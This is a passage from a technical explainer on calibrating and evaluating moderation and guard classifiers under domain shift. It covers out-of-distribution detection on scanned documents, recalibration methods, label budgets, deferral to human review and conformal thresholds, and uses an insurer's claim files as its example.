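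The best-known document tests use RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 pages, nearly all scanned, from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The pages date from 2006 or earlier and fall into 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) took six classifiers trained on these pages and tested them on two new collections. One had 1,002 documents in the same categories but from other sources, and most of these documents had never been on paper. The other had 3,415 documents that fitted none of the categories, including court filings and sheet music.

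Accuracy on the first collection was 15 to 33 percentage points lower than on the tobacco pages. Adding artificial scanner noise to the new documents made little difference for most classifiers, so the documents' clean appearance wasn't the main problem. The detectors separated tobacco pages from the out-of-category documents fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.923. But when the documents in the familiar categories also came from new sources, the AUROCs fell to between 0.554 and 0.753.

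Larson and Leach repeated the test in 2026 with thirteen trained models, some of which use the OCR text, and 2,915 out-of-category documents. These are some of the results for the energy score:

| Model | Input | AUROC, tobacco pages | AUROC, new sources | Out-of-category documents accepted (FPR95), new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image | 0.875 | 0.600 | 93.6% |
| Donut | Image | 0.960 | 0.840 | 74.8% |
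| RoBERTa | Text | 0.857 | 0.871 | 60.1% |
| LayoutLM | Text and layout | 0.865 | 0.858 | 59.5% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, layout and image | 0.907 | 0.838 | 74.1% |

The setting with new sources is closer to real use, because a deployer's ordinary files will rarely look like the training data. In that setting, a ResNet-50 threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the in-category documents also accepted 93.6 per cent of the others, which makes it close to useless. Even LayoutLM accepted 59.5 per cent of the others. If 200 of the insurer's 10,000 files were of an unfamiliar kind, a detector with LayoutLM's error rates would flag 81 of them, along with 490 ordinary files.

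Detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a fixed threshold. For LayoutLM on the tobacco pages, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.861 and the energy score 0.865, but the first accepted 58.1 per cent of the out-of-category documents and the second accepted 83.4 per cent.

Larson and Leach think the image models had learned what tobacco-company scans look like, so they could recognise a modern document only by its appearance. Most of the tobacco pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits, and erasing it from the test pages lowered the image models' AUROCs by 2.3 to 8.1 points, which supports this explanation. An insurer's detector might similarly treat any page with the company's barcode as familiar, regardless of its content.

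The nine models were also confident about documents that fitted no category, with average confidence between 0.82 and 0.93. About a tenth of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong. Retraining on corrected labels made the models much more accurate on documents from new sources, but it also made all nine more confident about the documents that fitted no category.

SigLIP 2, a general-purpose model that matches images with captions and was not trained on RVL-CDIP's categories, did better. It had an AUROC of 0.916 with documents from new sources and accepted 37 per cent of the out-of-category ones, or 24.5 per cent with a different confidence formula. But its AUROC on the tobacco pages was only 0.673. A model's confidence can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs only if the model classifies the familiar ones well, and the low AUROC is probably because SigLIP 2 classified just 54 per cent of the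 tobacco pages correctly and had low confidence scores for many.

Letting a language model reject a document in words was no more reliable. Larson and Leach added "none of the above" to the list of categories and gave four models only documents that fit none of the other categories. Depending on the instructions, Llama 4 Maverick rejected 3 to 8 per cent of them and Qwen 3 32B rejected 51 to 64 per cent. The researchers didn't measure how often the models wrongly rejected ordinary documents. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

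Other document tests have treated some arguably familiar kinds of document as unfamiliar. Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed four of RVL-CDIP's categories from training and used them as unfamiliar data, together with scientific posters and shop receipts. They found that page layout information was critical for detection, and that adding a component to handle it improved the results. But as Larson and Leach point out, RVL-CDIP's budget category already includes receipts, so a detector that accepted them was arguably right. A larger web collection that Sheikh and colleagues published in 2025 has the same problem with business cards, which RVL-CDIP files under résumés.

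### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong scores

Most of these tests count an input as unfamiliar if it belongs to a category the classifier doesn't have. Moderation has no such missing category, because a scanned letter is still either harmful or harmless. The insurer's case is closer to the documents from new sources, which have a correct label that the classifier may get wrong. When trained on the original labels, Larson and Leach's image models classified only 61 to 71 per cent of those documents correctly. The standard threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of them, so a detector could get an excellent result on the benchmark while accepting many documents that the classifier gets wrong.

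A detector can also set aside inputs that the classifier handles well. LayoutLM was 93.4 per cent accurate on the tobacco pages and 91.0 per cent on documents from new sources. A detector that perfectly identified the new sources would set aside all of those documents.

Some shifts don't make any individual input look unusual. If harm becomes rarer, each file can still resemble earlier ones. A detector that receives only pixels can't tell the two uses of the wound photo apart, and a polite threat may have features very close to those of an ordinary letter of complaint. OOD detection is therefore mainly useful against covariate shift, and even then it measures the change in the input rather than the error in the score.

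### Predicting whether a verdict is right

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, do this for guard models that return only a verdict. Their correctness model receives a text $x$ and the guard's verdict $\hat{y}$, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the correct label $y$:

$$c(x, \hat{y}) = P(y = \hat{y} \mid x, \hat{y})$$

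The researchers used 13 text datasets, which included harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless questions. They built each correctness model on 12 of them and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every dataset had been the test set. The guards were Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, whose own verdicts were right 58 to 69 per cent of the time.

The best correctness models were versions of GPT-5.4 given instructions and ten labelled examples. For Granite Guardian, the best version was right 84 per cent of the time about whether the guard's verdict was correct, compared with 58 per cent for trusting every verdict. The best gains over that baseline for the other two guards were 11 and 14 percentage points.

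GPT-5.4 didn't provide probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues measured calibration only for smaller correctness models. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.206, from a fine-tuned Phi-4 model that assessed GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts. Its probabilities were therefore off by about 20 percentage points on average. Trusting every verdict completely would have given an ECE of 0.307.

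The ranking was more useful. The same Phi-4 model had an AUROC of 0.781, and the 20 per cent of verdicts it rated most reliable were right about 37 percentage points more often than the 20 per cent it rated least reliable. With the best correctness model for each guard, a deployer could have kept 24 to 36 per cent of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10 per cent, compared with 33 to 44 per cent across all verdicts.

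To get those figures, the researchers used the test labels to find the threshold at which the error rate reached 10 per cent. A deployer without labels wouldn't know where to set that threshold and couldn't infer it from such poorly calibrated probabilities.

A model that predicts whether a guard's safe-or-unsafe verdict is right is also predicting whether the input is harmful. If the guard labels a letter safe and the correctness model gives that verdict a 0.7 chance of being right, the implied probability of harm is 0.3. The correctness model is in effect a second moderation classifier, and a change of domain can make it miscalibrated too. Some of GPT-5.4's success may come from classifying inputs more accurately than the guards, which would explain why it helped the weakest guard most. It didn't help Granite Guardian on a dataset of attacks on an email assistant. None of the datasets contained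 scans or photos.

Privacy rules can also limit this approach. An insurer might not want another model to read its customers' medical reports. Faulkner and colleagues tested a version that received only a noisy, coded fingerprint of each text. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it could keep 14.4 per cent of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2 per cent of those from the other two guards.

### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

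Better methods may improve these results, but any detector is limited in what it can learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when detection is learnable in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best achievable result as the data grow. The same guarantee must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

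They prove that this is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose half of a classifier's training messages are complaints and half are questions. One insurer's unfamiliar files look exactly like the complaints, and another's exactly like the questions. A detector that treats complaints as less familiar has an AUROC of 0.75 at the first insurer, the best possible there, but 0.25 at the second. Treating questions as less familiar reverses the figures, and the two AUROCs also add up to 1 under any other rule. As in Afrin and Shihab's proof, it is impossible to tell which case applies from more data of the same kind.

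Ruling out overlap doesn't always solve the problem. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection across all non-overlapping combinations is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital files meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because there are so many possible files. Even a black-and-white thumbnail of 10 by 10 pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible versions.

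Detection is learnable under some narrower assumptions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A holiday photo among scanned forms would meet this condition, but the insurer can often find it by file type. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different methods.

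*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. A deployer may therefore not know in advance how much data is enough. The impossibility results also assume that the algorithm never receives an example of the unfamiliar data. If an insurer collects and labels some of its own claim files, that assumption no longer holds for files of the same kind.

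## Can recalibration restore the meaning of the scores?

A deployer with labelled examples from a new domain can recalibrate the scores, adjusting them after training to match how often reviewers find harm. This can work well if the classifier still ranks the new items sensibly. Corrections fitted on one dataset have helped much less on others, and corrections made without labels have sometimes made the scores worse.

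### Three ways to adjust a score

Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, the temperature $T$. Pinneri and Louizos give this formula for a guard model with two labels:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the original score, $p'$ is the new one, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability. Dividing the log-odds by $T$ is the same as taking the $T$-th root of the odds. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, so with $T = 2$ the new odds are 3 and the new score is 0.75. The deployer picks the $T$ that makes the labels in a checked sample most likely.

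Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number, $a$, and adds another, $b$. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero. The odds correction for a new base rate is the special case in which $a$ is 1. The last column of this table uses $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.1$:

| Original score | Temperature scaling, $T = 2$ | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
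| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, because no score crosses 0.5. Decisions at other thresholds can change. For example, a deployer who blocks at 0.8 would stop blocking the item whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.67 would block the same items as before. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't improve the tradeoff between misses and false alarms, but it can make the results of a threshold easier to predict.

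Platt scaling can correct for a large change in base rate, but temperature scaling can't, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. When the share of harmful items falls from 20 per cent in chat to 1 per cent in the insurer's files, a score of 0.5 should become about 0.04.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the score rises. Suppose the insurer checks 50 files at each of four scores:

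| Score | Harmful files, of 50 | Observed share | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 8% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 30% | 30% |

The shares at 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their average share. It can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling, but Roitman notes that it needs more labelled data to avoid fitting noise.

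### Results on familiar data

To test temperature scaling on six general-purpose models, Hu pooled the seven Safety-Flag benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model.

The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all six models had been overconfident. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Recalibration didn't change Llama's verdicts, so it still flagged 85 per cent of harmless items, but its confidence now reflected how often it was wrong. This was close to a best case for recalibration, because both halves came from the same benchmarks and had about the same share of harmful items.

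Results for dedicated guards vary more. On BeaverTails, Pinneri and Louizos reduced the ECE of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 0.256 to 0.174 and that of the larger ShieldGemma from 0.484 to 0.385. Granite Guardian was already fairly well calibrated. Its larger version stayed at 0.087, and its smaller version got slightly worse.

ShieldGemma's fitted temperature was 5, the highest value allowed. A higher temperature would probably have lowered the ECE further without making the scores more useful. The model was right about only 47.6 per cent of the items, so moving every score almost to 0.5 would reduce the ECE for label confidence to about 0.02, and the scores would correctly show that its verdicts were no better than guesses.

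### Corrections fitted on one dataset and used on another

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test. They had no separate fitting data for most of their datasets, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used it everywhere. Their published averages include XSTest itself, which flatters the method. Separating it from the other six sets of prompts gives these ECEs:

| Guard model | XSTest, before | XSTest, after | Other six sets, before | Other six sets, after |
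|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.205 | 0.094 | 0.298 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.139 | 0.115 | 0.165 | 0.169 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 0.235 | 0.187 | 0.226 | 0.235 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 0.186 | 0.114 | 0.225 | 0.235 |
| WildGuard | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.160 | 0.156 |

Calibration improved for every guard on XSTest. On the other sets, it improved slightly for three guards and got slightly worse for the other three. Temperature scaling was somewhat more useful for chatbot responses, where it reduced the average ECE for eight of nine guards, though never by more than 0.033. All these datasets contain chat text, and scanned pages or photos would be a bigger change.

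Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. They gave the guard a blank prompt, treated any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and divided its probabilities for real prompts by those for the blank one. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5 per cent probability of being safe. If it gives a real prompt a 90 per cent probability of being safe, the adjusted probability of it being unsafe is 51 per cent, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

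For prompts, contextual calibration had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods tested for four of six guards. It reduced Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 0.229 to 0.200 but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. WildGuard had given the blank input used for calibration a 99.5 per cent probability of being safe, so the adjustment multiplied the odds of harm by 199 and turned a score of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.001 on HarmBench, where every request is harmful, but rose to 0.587 on OpenAI's dataset. For responses, the method worsened the calibration of seven of nine guards.

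*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) found that a similar adjustment can worsen calibration even more. On financial news, using content-free inputs to correct the scores of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list, raised its ECE from 0.107 to 0.472. Content-free inputs are a poor way to estimate a model's bias on real text, and probably a worse way to estimate it on scanned pages.

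### A separate correction for each domain

The insurer could instead fit separate corrections for chat messages, scanned pages and photos, using labelled examples of each. No published study appears to have tested this for moderation scores, but research on emotion classifiers gives some idea of what to expect.

In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained separate classifiers for five emotions on Reddit comments, film subtitles and social media posts. The classifier trained on social media posts labelled 70.8 per cent of the posts as fearful, while the one trained on Reddit comments labelled only 7.6 per cent of the same posts. But the two ranked the posts in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. In such a case, most of the disagreement is in the scale of the scores, which recalibration can correct.

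The researchers then used each classifier on the other two collections and measured how much worse its Brier score was than that of a classifier trained on the target collection. These are the averages over all 30 combinations of emotion, source and target:

| Correction | Information needed about the target | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.112 |
| Odds correction | Its base rate | 0.055 |
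| Offset $b$ only | Labelled examples | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | Labelled examples | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled examples | 0.023 |

Changing the offset $b$ alone removed 72 per cent of the excess error, and the more flexible methods removed little more. An insurer with few labels could therefore fit one value of $a$ to all its data and a separate $b$ for each domain.

The averages combine very different results across domains. An offset reduced the excess from 0.172 to 0.008 for classifiers trained on social media posts and used on Reddit, but only from 0.191 to 0.081 for classifiers trained on subtitles and used on the social media posts.

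Thresholds also need to be set separately for each domain. Classifiers trained on subtitles had an average F1 of 0.023 on social media posts when their thresholds were also chosen on subtitles. Choosing new thresholds on labelled posts raised the average to 0.562, compared with 0.702 for classifiers trained on the posts.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

The odds correction needs the new base rate, which a deployer rarely knows. If nothing else has changed, unlabelled scores are enough to estimate it. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 80 per cent of harmful chat messages and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and 0.05 to all the others. If 20 per cent of messages are harmful, these scores are calibrated. In the insurer's files, 8.75 per cent of items score 0.8. If $\pi$ is the new base rate, then

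$$0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi) = 0.0875$$

so $\pi$ is 5 per cent.

Most classifiers give many different scores, so researchers often use expectation–maximisation (EM), a method that alternates between two steps:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i\,\pi/\pi_0}{s_i\,\pi/\pi_0 + (1-s_i)(1-\pi)/(1-\pi_0)}, \qquad \pi \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the original score of item $i$, $\pi_0$ is the old base rate and $N$ is the number of new items. The first step corrects every score for the current estimate of the base rate, starting from $\pi_0$. The second step averages the corrected scores to get the new estimate. In the insurer's example, the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 11.6, 8.4 and 6.9, and eventually settles at 5.

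The method fails if harmless files resemble harmful chat. Suppose only 1 per cent of the files are harmful, but the classifier gives 10 per cent of the harmless ones a score of 0.8 because of their medical language. Then 10.7 per cent of all files score 0.8, and the same calculation gives a base rate of 7.6 per cent. The insurer can't tell from the scores alone that this estimate is more than seven times the true rate.

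Iqbal and colleagues tested EM under conditions that favour it, changing only how common each category was. On a dataset of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts, EM reduced Jev's average ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating with labelled examples before applying EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of Jev's error was present before the shift, and EM isn't designed to correct that kind of error.

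Jev has no known training base rate for the task, so the researchers started EM from its average prediction on unlabelled development data. Starting from the true share of each category instead made the ECE higher than applying no correction. EM needs a base rate that is consistent with the model's own scores, and the true base rate isn't consistent with a biased model's scores.

In Öhman and Koufakou's test, where the text changed as well, EM worsened the excess Brier score from 0.112 to 0.122, and to 0.125 when they first calibrated the classifier on its original domain. The odds correction had halved the error using base rates from the training labels, so the insurer would do better to estimate its base rate by checking a random sample of files.

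### Are 50 labels enough?

Roitman's handbook states that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new domain are enough to recover most of a model's calibration. It recommends collecting 50 to 200 and suggests that this typically closes 80 to 90 per cent of the calibration gap.

The source cited for the 50-label claim doesn't appear to support it. The reference leads to a paper with a different title, *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026), whose main results are mathematical bounds and not an experiment with 50 labels. Li and Yang ask how much a deployer gains by recalibrating several related questions together. With $m$ questions and $n$ labels for each, the average error of the best method is roughly

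$$\frac{1}{(mn)^{2/3}} + \min\!\left(d^2, \frac{1}{n}\right) + \min\!\left(d^2, v^2, \left(\frac{v}{n}\right)^{2/3}\right)$$

The first term comes from learning the shape that the correction curves share, which uses all the labels. The other terms come from learning how each question's curve differs from that shape. Here, $d$ limits how far a question's curve lies from the shared one, and $v$ limits how much that distance varies along the curve.

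If the insurer treats its three domains as three questions and has 50 labels for each, learning the shared shape adds about 0.035 to the error, compared with 0.074 for learning one domain's curve alone. A constant offset for each domain adds at most 0.02. The formula ignores constant factors, so these numbers can only be compared roughly. It also assumes every domain has the same distribution of scores, which is unlikely for chat, scans and photos. Still, it supports sharing part of the correction and fitting a separate offset for each domain.

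Experiments partly support the 50-label figure. Öhman and Koufakou found that about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set for film subtitles. The Reddit collection needed more because small samples often contained no examples of a rare emotion. For social media posts, extra labels made little difference because the remaining error wasn't due to a shortage of data. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) found little gain from calibrating a text model with more than about 100 labels. *MedJev* (2026) tried 25 to 1,000 labels for medical predictions and found that relatively few were enough to improve the probabilities.

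Fifty labelled files may be enough for a simple correction when harm is common. But when only 1 per cent of files are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no harmful files, and the insurer can't fit a useful curve without any.

Checking a larger share of the high-scoring files than of the rest helps, as long as the insurer weights the results. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 files score above 0.5. It could check all of these and a random 300 of the other 9,800. Each of the 300 then represents about 33 files, so it should count about 33 times as much in the fit as a high-scoring file. Without these weights, the corrected scores would greatly overstate how common harm is.

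### When the service returns only levels

A deployer can't apply temperature scaling to a service that returns only "low" or "4". It can instead have reviewers check a random sample at each level in each domain, without seeing the level, and record how often they find harm and how severe it is. The resulting table might look like this, with invented figures:

| Domain | Service's level | Items checked | Harmful | Rated 4 or higher by reviewers |
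|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0 | 300 | 1% | 0% |
| Chat | 4 | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Scanned pages | 0 | 300 | 0% | 0% |
| Scanned pages | 4 | 100 | 40% | 15% |
| Photos | 0 | 300 | 2% | 1% |
| Photos | 4 | 100 | 60% | 50% |

With these results, the insurer might block chat messages at level 4 but not scanned pages, since most of the flagged pages are harmless. The percentages are only estimates. If reviewers find harm in 40 of 100 scanned pages, the true share could plausibly be between 30 and 50 per cent.

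The level-0 rows need the most checking, because they contain the misses. Finding no harm in a sample doesn't show that there is none. If the true rate of harm is $r$, the chance of finding none in $n$ random pages is $(1-r)^n$. For 300 pages and a rate of 1 per cent, that chance is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A clean sample of 300 would therefore be unlikely if the rate were 1 per cent or more, and the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of pages checked:

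| Random pages checked, no harm found | Upper limit on the rate of harm (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1 per cent still allows for up to 1,000 harmful pages among 100,000 level-0 pages. If the true rate were one in 500, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful pages more than half the time.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful page. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit rises to about 1.25 per cent. Pages from the same file tend to resemble each other, so the insurer should sample no more than one page from each file. It also needs a separate sample for each domain, since 300 clean chat messages are no evidence about scanned pages.

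### What recalibration can't repair

If a service reads only the first 1,000 characters of a letter, a threat later in the letter can't affect its score. If reviewers found that 2 per cent of such letters were harmful, the insurer could raise all their scores to 0.02, but that wouldn't show which letters contain threats. Recalibration has the same limit when OpenAI's service returns 0 for a category it doesn't check in images.

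Recalibration can do little with saturated scores, such as GuardReasoner-VL's zeros and ones. A score of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so temperature scaling can't change it. Isotonic regression could turn the ones into 0.7 and the zeros into 0.1, but the insurer would still have only two groups of items. Jev also gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero in 0.4 to 7 per cent of test items, and EM can't raise a zero.

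These methods cannot repair poor ranking, because they cannot move a lower-scoring item above a higher-scoring one. Öhman and Koufakou found that classifiers used outside their own collection lost 55 per cent of their ability to separate positive from negative items, and 82 per cent for surprise. The classifier trained on subtitles ranked the post "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" above about 77 per cent of posts for surprise, while the one trained on social media posts ranked it above only 5 per cent. Even isotonic regression left the subtitle classifier with a large excess error for surprise. Prompt injection detectors like ProtectAI, which ranked some attacks below harmless documents, would have the same problem.

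Recalibration also fits the scores to whatever standard the reviewers use, even if it is a chat rubric that doesn't suit claim files. The insurer therefore needs to choose a rubric for each domain before paying for labels.

### When the model changes

A correction applies only to the classifier version the deployer fitted it to. The deployer should therefore refit it when OpenAI upgrades its moderation model, as OpenAI warns, or when moving to a new Gemini model, whose filter may differ from the previous one's.

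A deployer can detect changes by regularly rescoring a fixed set of labelled items from each domain. Small differences don't necessarily mean the vendor has changed anything. Iqbal and colleagues sent the same items to a single version of Jev four times. Its predictions were the same for at least 96 per cent of the items in each dataset, but its probabilities sometimes differed by as much as 0.29. A deployer should therefore score the set several times at the start to learn how much the results normally vary.

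Roitman describes a more formal arrangement called a probability contract. It sets a limit on calibration error and specifies the kind of input the limit covers, how often someone checks it and what happens if a check fails. An insurer would need separate terms for chat, scans and photos, because an upgrade could improve the scores in one domain and worsen them in another.

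## When should an item go to a human reviewer?

An item should go to a reviewer when an automatic decision has a higher expected loss than a review. Withholding the automatic decision is called abstention, and sending the item to a person is called deferral. This rule depends on calibrated scores, and it never sends harmful items to review if the classifier scores them as almost certainly harmless. Deployers have to look for those items in other ways, usually with too few reviewers.

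### The cost of each decision

Suppose a miss costs the insurer 50, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.5, and reviewers are always right. If a file has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected cost of passing it is $50p$ and that of blocking it is $1-p$. Passing is cheaper than review when $p$ is below 1 per cent, and blocking is cheaper when $p$ is above 50 per cent. Files in between should go to a reviewer.

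| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.5 | Pass |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Review |
| 20% | 10.00 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Review |
| 70% | 35.00 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Block |

The penalty for a miss depends on severity. If the penalty for missing a threat of violence is 500, the lower boundary for threats falls to 0.1 per cent. A severity score could help set this penalty, but only if a given score indicates the same severity in the new domain as in the old one.

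Miscalibration causes errors at both boundaries. Suppose the scores are calibrated on chat, where 20 per cent of messages are harmful, and the insurer's files differ only in having a base rate of 1 per cent. The odds correction then converts a score of 0.2 to a 1 per cent chance of harm, and a score of 0.96 to a 50 per cent chance. If the insurer keeps the old boundaries, it will review files scored between 0.01 and 0.2 that it should pass, and block files scored between 0.5 and 0.96 that it should review.

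Overconfidence has the opposite effect at the lower boundary. If the scores need a temperature of 2 to correct them, a file scored at 0.005 has a 6.6 per cent chance of being harmful. Passing it costs 3.3 on average, more than six times the cost of a review. At that temperature, the insurer should pass only files scored below about 0.0001.

Hu uses a similar calculation, without the option of review, to choose between models. With $\pi$ for the base rate and $\lambda$ for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the cost per item is

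$$R = (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate} + \pi\lambda\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

OLMo is the cheapest model when harm is rare and a missed harmful item costs the same as a false alarm. It missed 54 per cent of harmful items but raised few false alarms. At the insurer's costs, with 1 per cent of items harmful, Google's Gemma-2-9B would be cheaper, at 0.31 per item compared with 0.37 for OLMo.

### Error on the items that stay automated

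Researchers evaluate abstention with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of items the system decides automatically, and risk is the error rate on those items. The evaluator sends the least confident decisions to people first and plots the risk as coverage falls. If low confidence is a good sign of error, the risk falls too. The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so temperature scaling doesn't change it.

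Hu measured this for the general-purpose models in Safety-Flag:

| Model | Error with no review | Error after 20% reviewed | Error after 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

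Confidence was useful for every model, since reviewing random items would leave these error rates unchanged on average. It was least useful for OLMo, despite OLMo's low expected calibration error (ECE). When the less confident half of the items went to review, the other half still contained 38 per cent of OLMo's errors, compared with 16 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's.

The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Among the dedicated guards, WildGuard did best with 0.069. ShieldGemma did worst with 0.174, which was also worse than the general-purpose models' average of 0.140, although ShieldGemma was better calibrated than they were on average. For all six general-purpose models, token probabilities were better than stated confidence at ranking errors, even though stated confidence was better calibrated. A deployer using one of these models may therefore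 want to choose items for review by token probability and use stated confidence to estimate probabilities.

### Learning when to escalate

A model's confidence predicts its errors less well when the domain changes. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a question-answering model on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. When it used its own probabilities to decide when to abstain, it could answer only 48 per cent of all the questions while maintaining 80 per cent accuracy.

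Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether each answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on examples from the familiar dataset and from a third dataset that wasn't in the test. Coverage rose to 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent when they used familiar examples alone. If the model had known exactly which answers were wrong, coverage would have been 75 per cent. Labelled scans might also help an insurer decide which photos to review, but probably not by much.

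In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) described a moderation system that sent a decision to a person if its predicted chance of being right was below a threshold. General-purpose language models answered yes, no or "inconclusive", and a second model used these answers, the token probabilities and the stated confidence to predict whether each decision was right.

GPT-4o mini misclassified about 150 of the roughly 900 test items from OpenAI's moderation dataset. The best simple confidence rule sent 331 items to review, and the published F1 scores imply that 117 of these were errors. The learned model sent only 148 items, of which 105 were errors, so reviewers would have caught nearly as many errors while checking less than half as many items.

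The reported savings are less reliable. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at \$38 for the learned model and \$132 for the simple rule, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the avoided error and then also subtracts it. Counting the benefit once gives about \$118 for the learned model, \$207 for the simple rule and \$127 for no review. Review saves so little because the study set the cost of a review at 64 per cent of the cost of an error. It would save much more at the insurer's costs, where a review costs 1 per cent as much as a miss.

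The learned model was also less dependable on short videos than on text. On text, it was better than the best simple rule at ranking correct decisions above wrong ones for all seven models tested. On short videos, it was worse than the best simple rule for six of nine models. The video experiments had about 800 training examples, compared with about 3,500 for text, which may explain some of the difference.

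Bachar and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for an inconclusive answer. If evidence is missing, as with an illegible fax, they recommend sending the item to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, they recommend changing the policy, which would be more useful to an insurer than having people debate the same kind of wound photo every day.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

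Conformal methods choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use one to limit false alarms. The deployer scores $n$ items that people have confirmed are harmless and compares each new item's score, $s$, with theirs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless items that score } s \text{ or higher}}{n+1}$$

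This $p$ is low when few harmless items score as high as the new one, but it is not the probability of harm. If the insurer has 999 harmless files and four of them score at least as high as a new file, $p$ is 0.005. Flagging every file with a $p$ of 0.01 or less would flag at most 1 per cent of harmless files on average.

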